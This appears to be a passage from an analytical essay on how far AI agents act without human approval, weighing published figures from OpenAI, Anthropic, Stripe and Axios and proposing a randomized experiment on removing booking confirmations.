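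The newest products are harder to classify. On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that take on continuing responsibilities and work while the user is away. 凤凰网's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) gives the example of an agent that revises the plans for a product launch overnight. The user still receives the new plans the next morning and can reject them. OpenAI also announced specialist versions for accounting, marketing and legal work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), so it is selling narrower agents alongside the general one.

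The explanation based on review fits the published uses better, but it assumes that people do review the work. If someone forwards a contract without reading it, the agent's draft becomes final without review. Waymo also shows that a product can expand without review of each action. It has expanded to more cities even though no passenger checks each turn before the car makes it and a mistake can kill. But it expanded slowly, with far more evidence than most agent builders have, and kept to the single job of driving.

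### Evidence from unattended actions

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often agents buy, pay and send messages without approval, and how often they do so wrongly. If better models are making narrow products unnecessary, each improvement should lead users to allow more non-refundable purchases and large payments without approval, and losses per transaction should not rise. If agents are spreading mainly into reviewed work, the number of drafts should grow much faster than the number of actions taken without approval.

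The figures need to be separate for each kind of action and each range of possible loss, because a single total could mislead. Suppose the household in the earlier example lets its agent order groceries and book restaurants unattended, but approves every flight and rent payment. The agent then does 64 of its 78 tasks a year, or 82%, unattended. But groceries account for only about 14% of the money the household spends on groceries, flights and rent. A provider that published only the share of unattended tasks would seem to have solved the problem of costly errors, when it had avoided the problem by having users approve the large payments.

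Anthropic has published some evidence of this kind. In its sample of 998,481 agent actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, but the published results don't show how many of those a person had approved. On an autonomy scale from 1 to 10, restaurant reservations were among the tasks that scored 3 to 4, meaning the agents mostly followed explicit instructions. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and cryptocurrency trades 7.7.

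The cryptocurrency trades may not be evidence that people already let agents handle money alone, because Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Its results also don't show whether the trades made or lost money, and the data are from before the growth of mid-2026.

Individual users do delegate small errands. In Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, a reporter describes using agents to file expense reports, sort email, make hair appointments and report stolen packages. Most mistakes in these errands would be easy to correct. Stripe's $20 million in agent orders over the Black Friday weekend shows that agents also buy things, but the figure doesn't show how many of those orders shoppers approved first.

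A provider could get stronger evidence from an experiment. Once its agent had met the requirement for unattended flight bookings, the provider could remove the confirmation step for a random half of its customers and cover any losses. It could compare wrong bookings, refunds and repeat use between the two groups over several months. Letting customers choose would be less informative, because those with simple trips would probably be the first to turn confirmation off.
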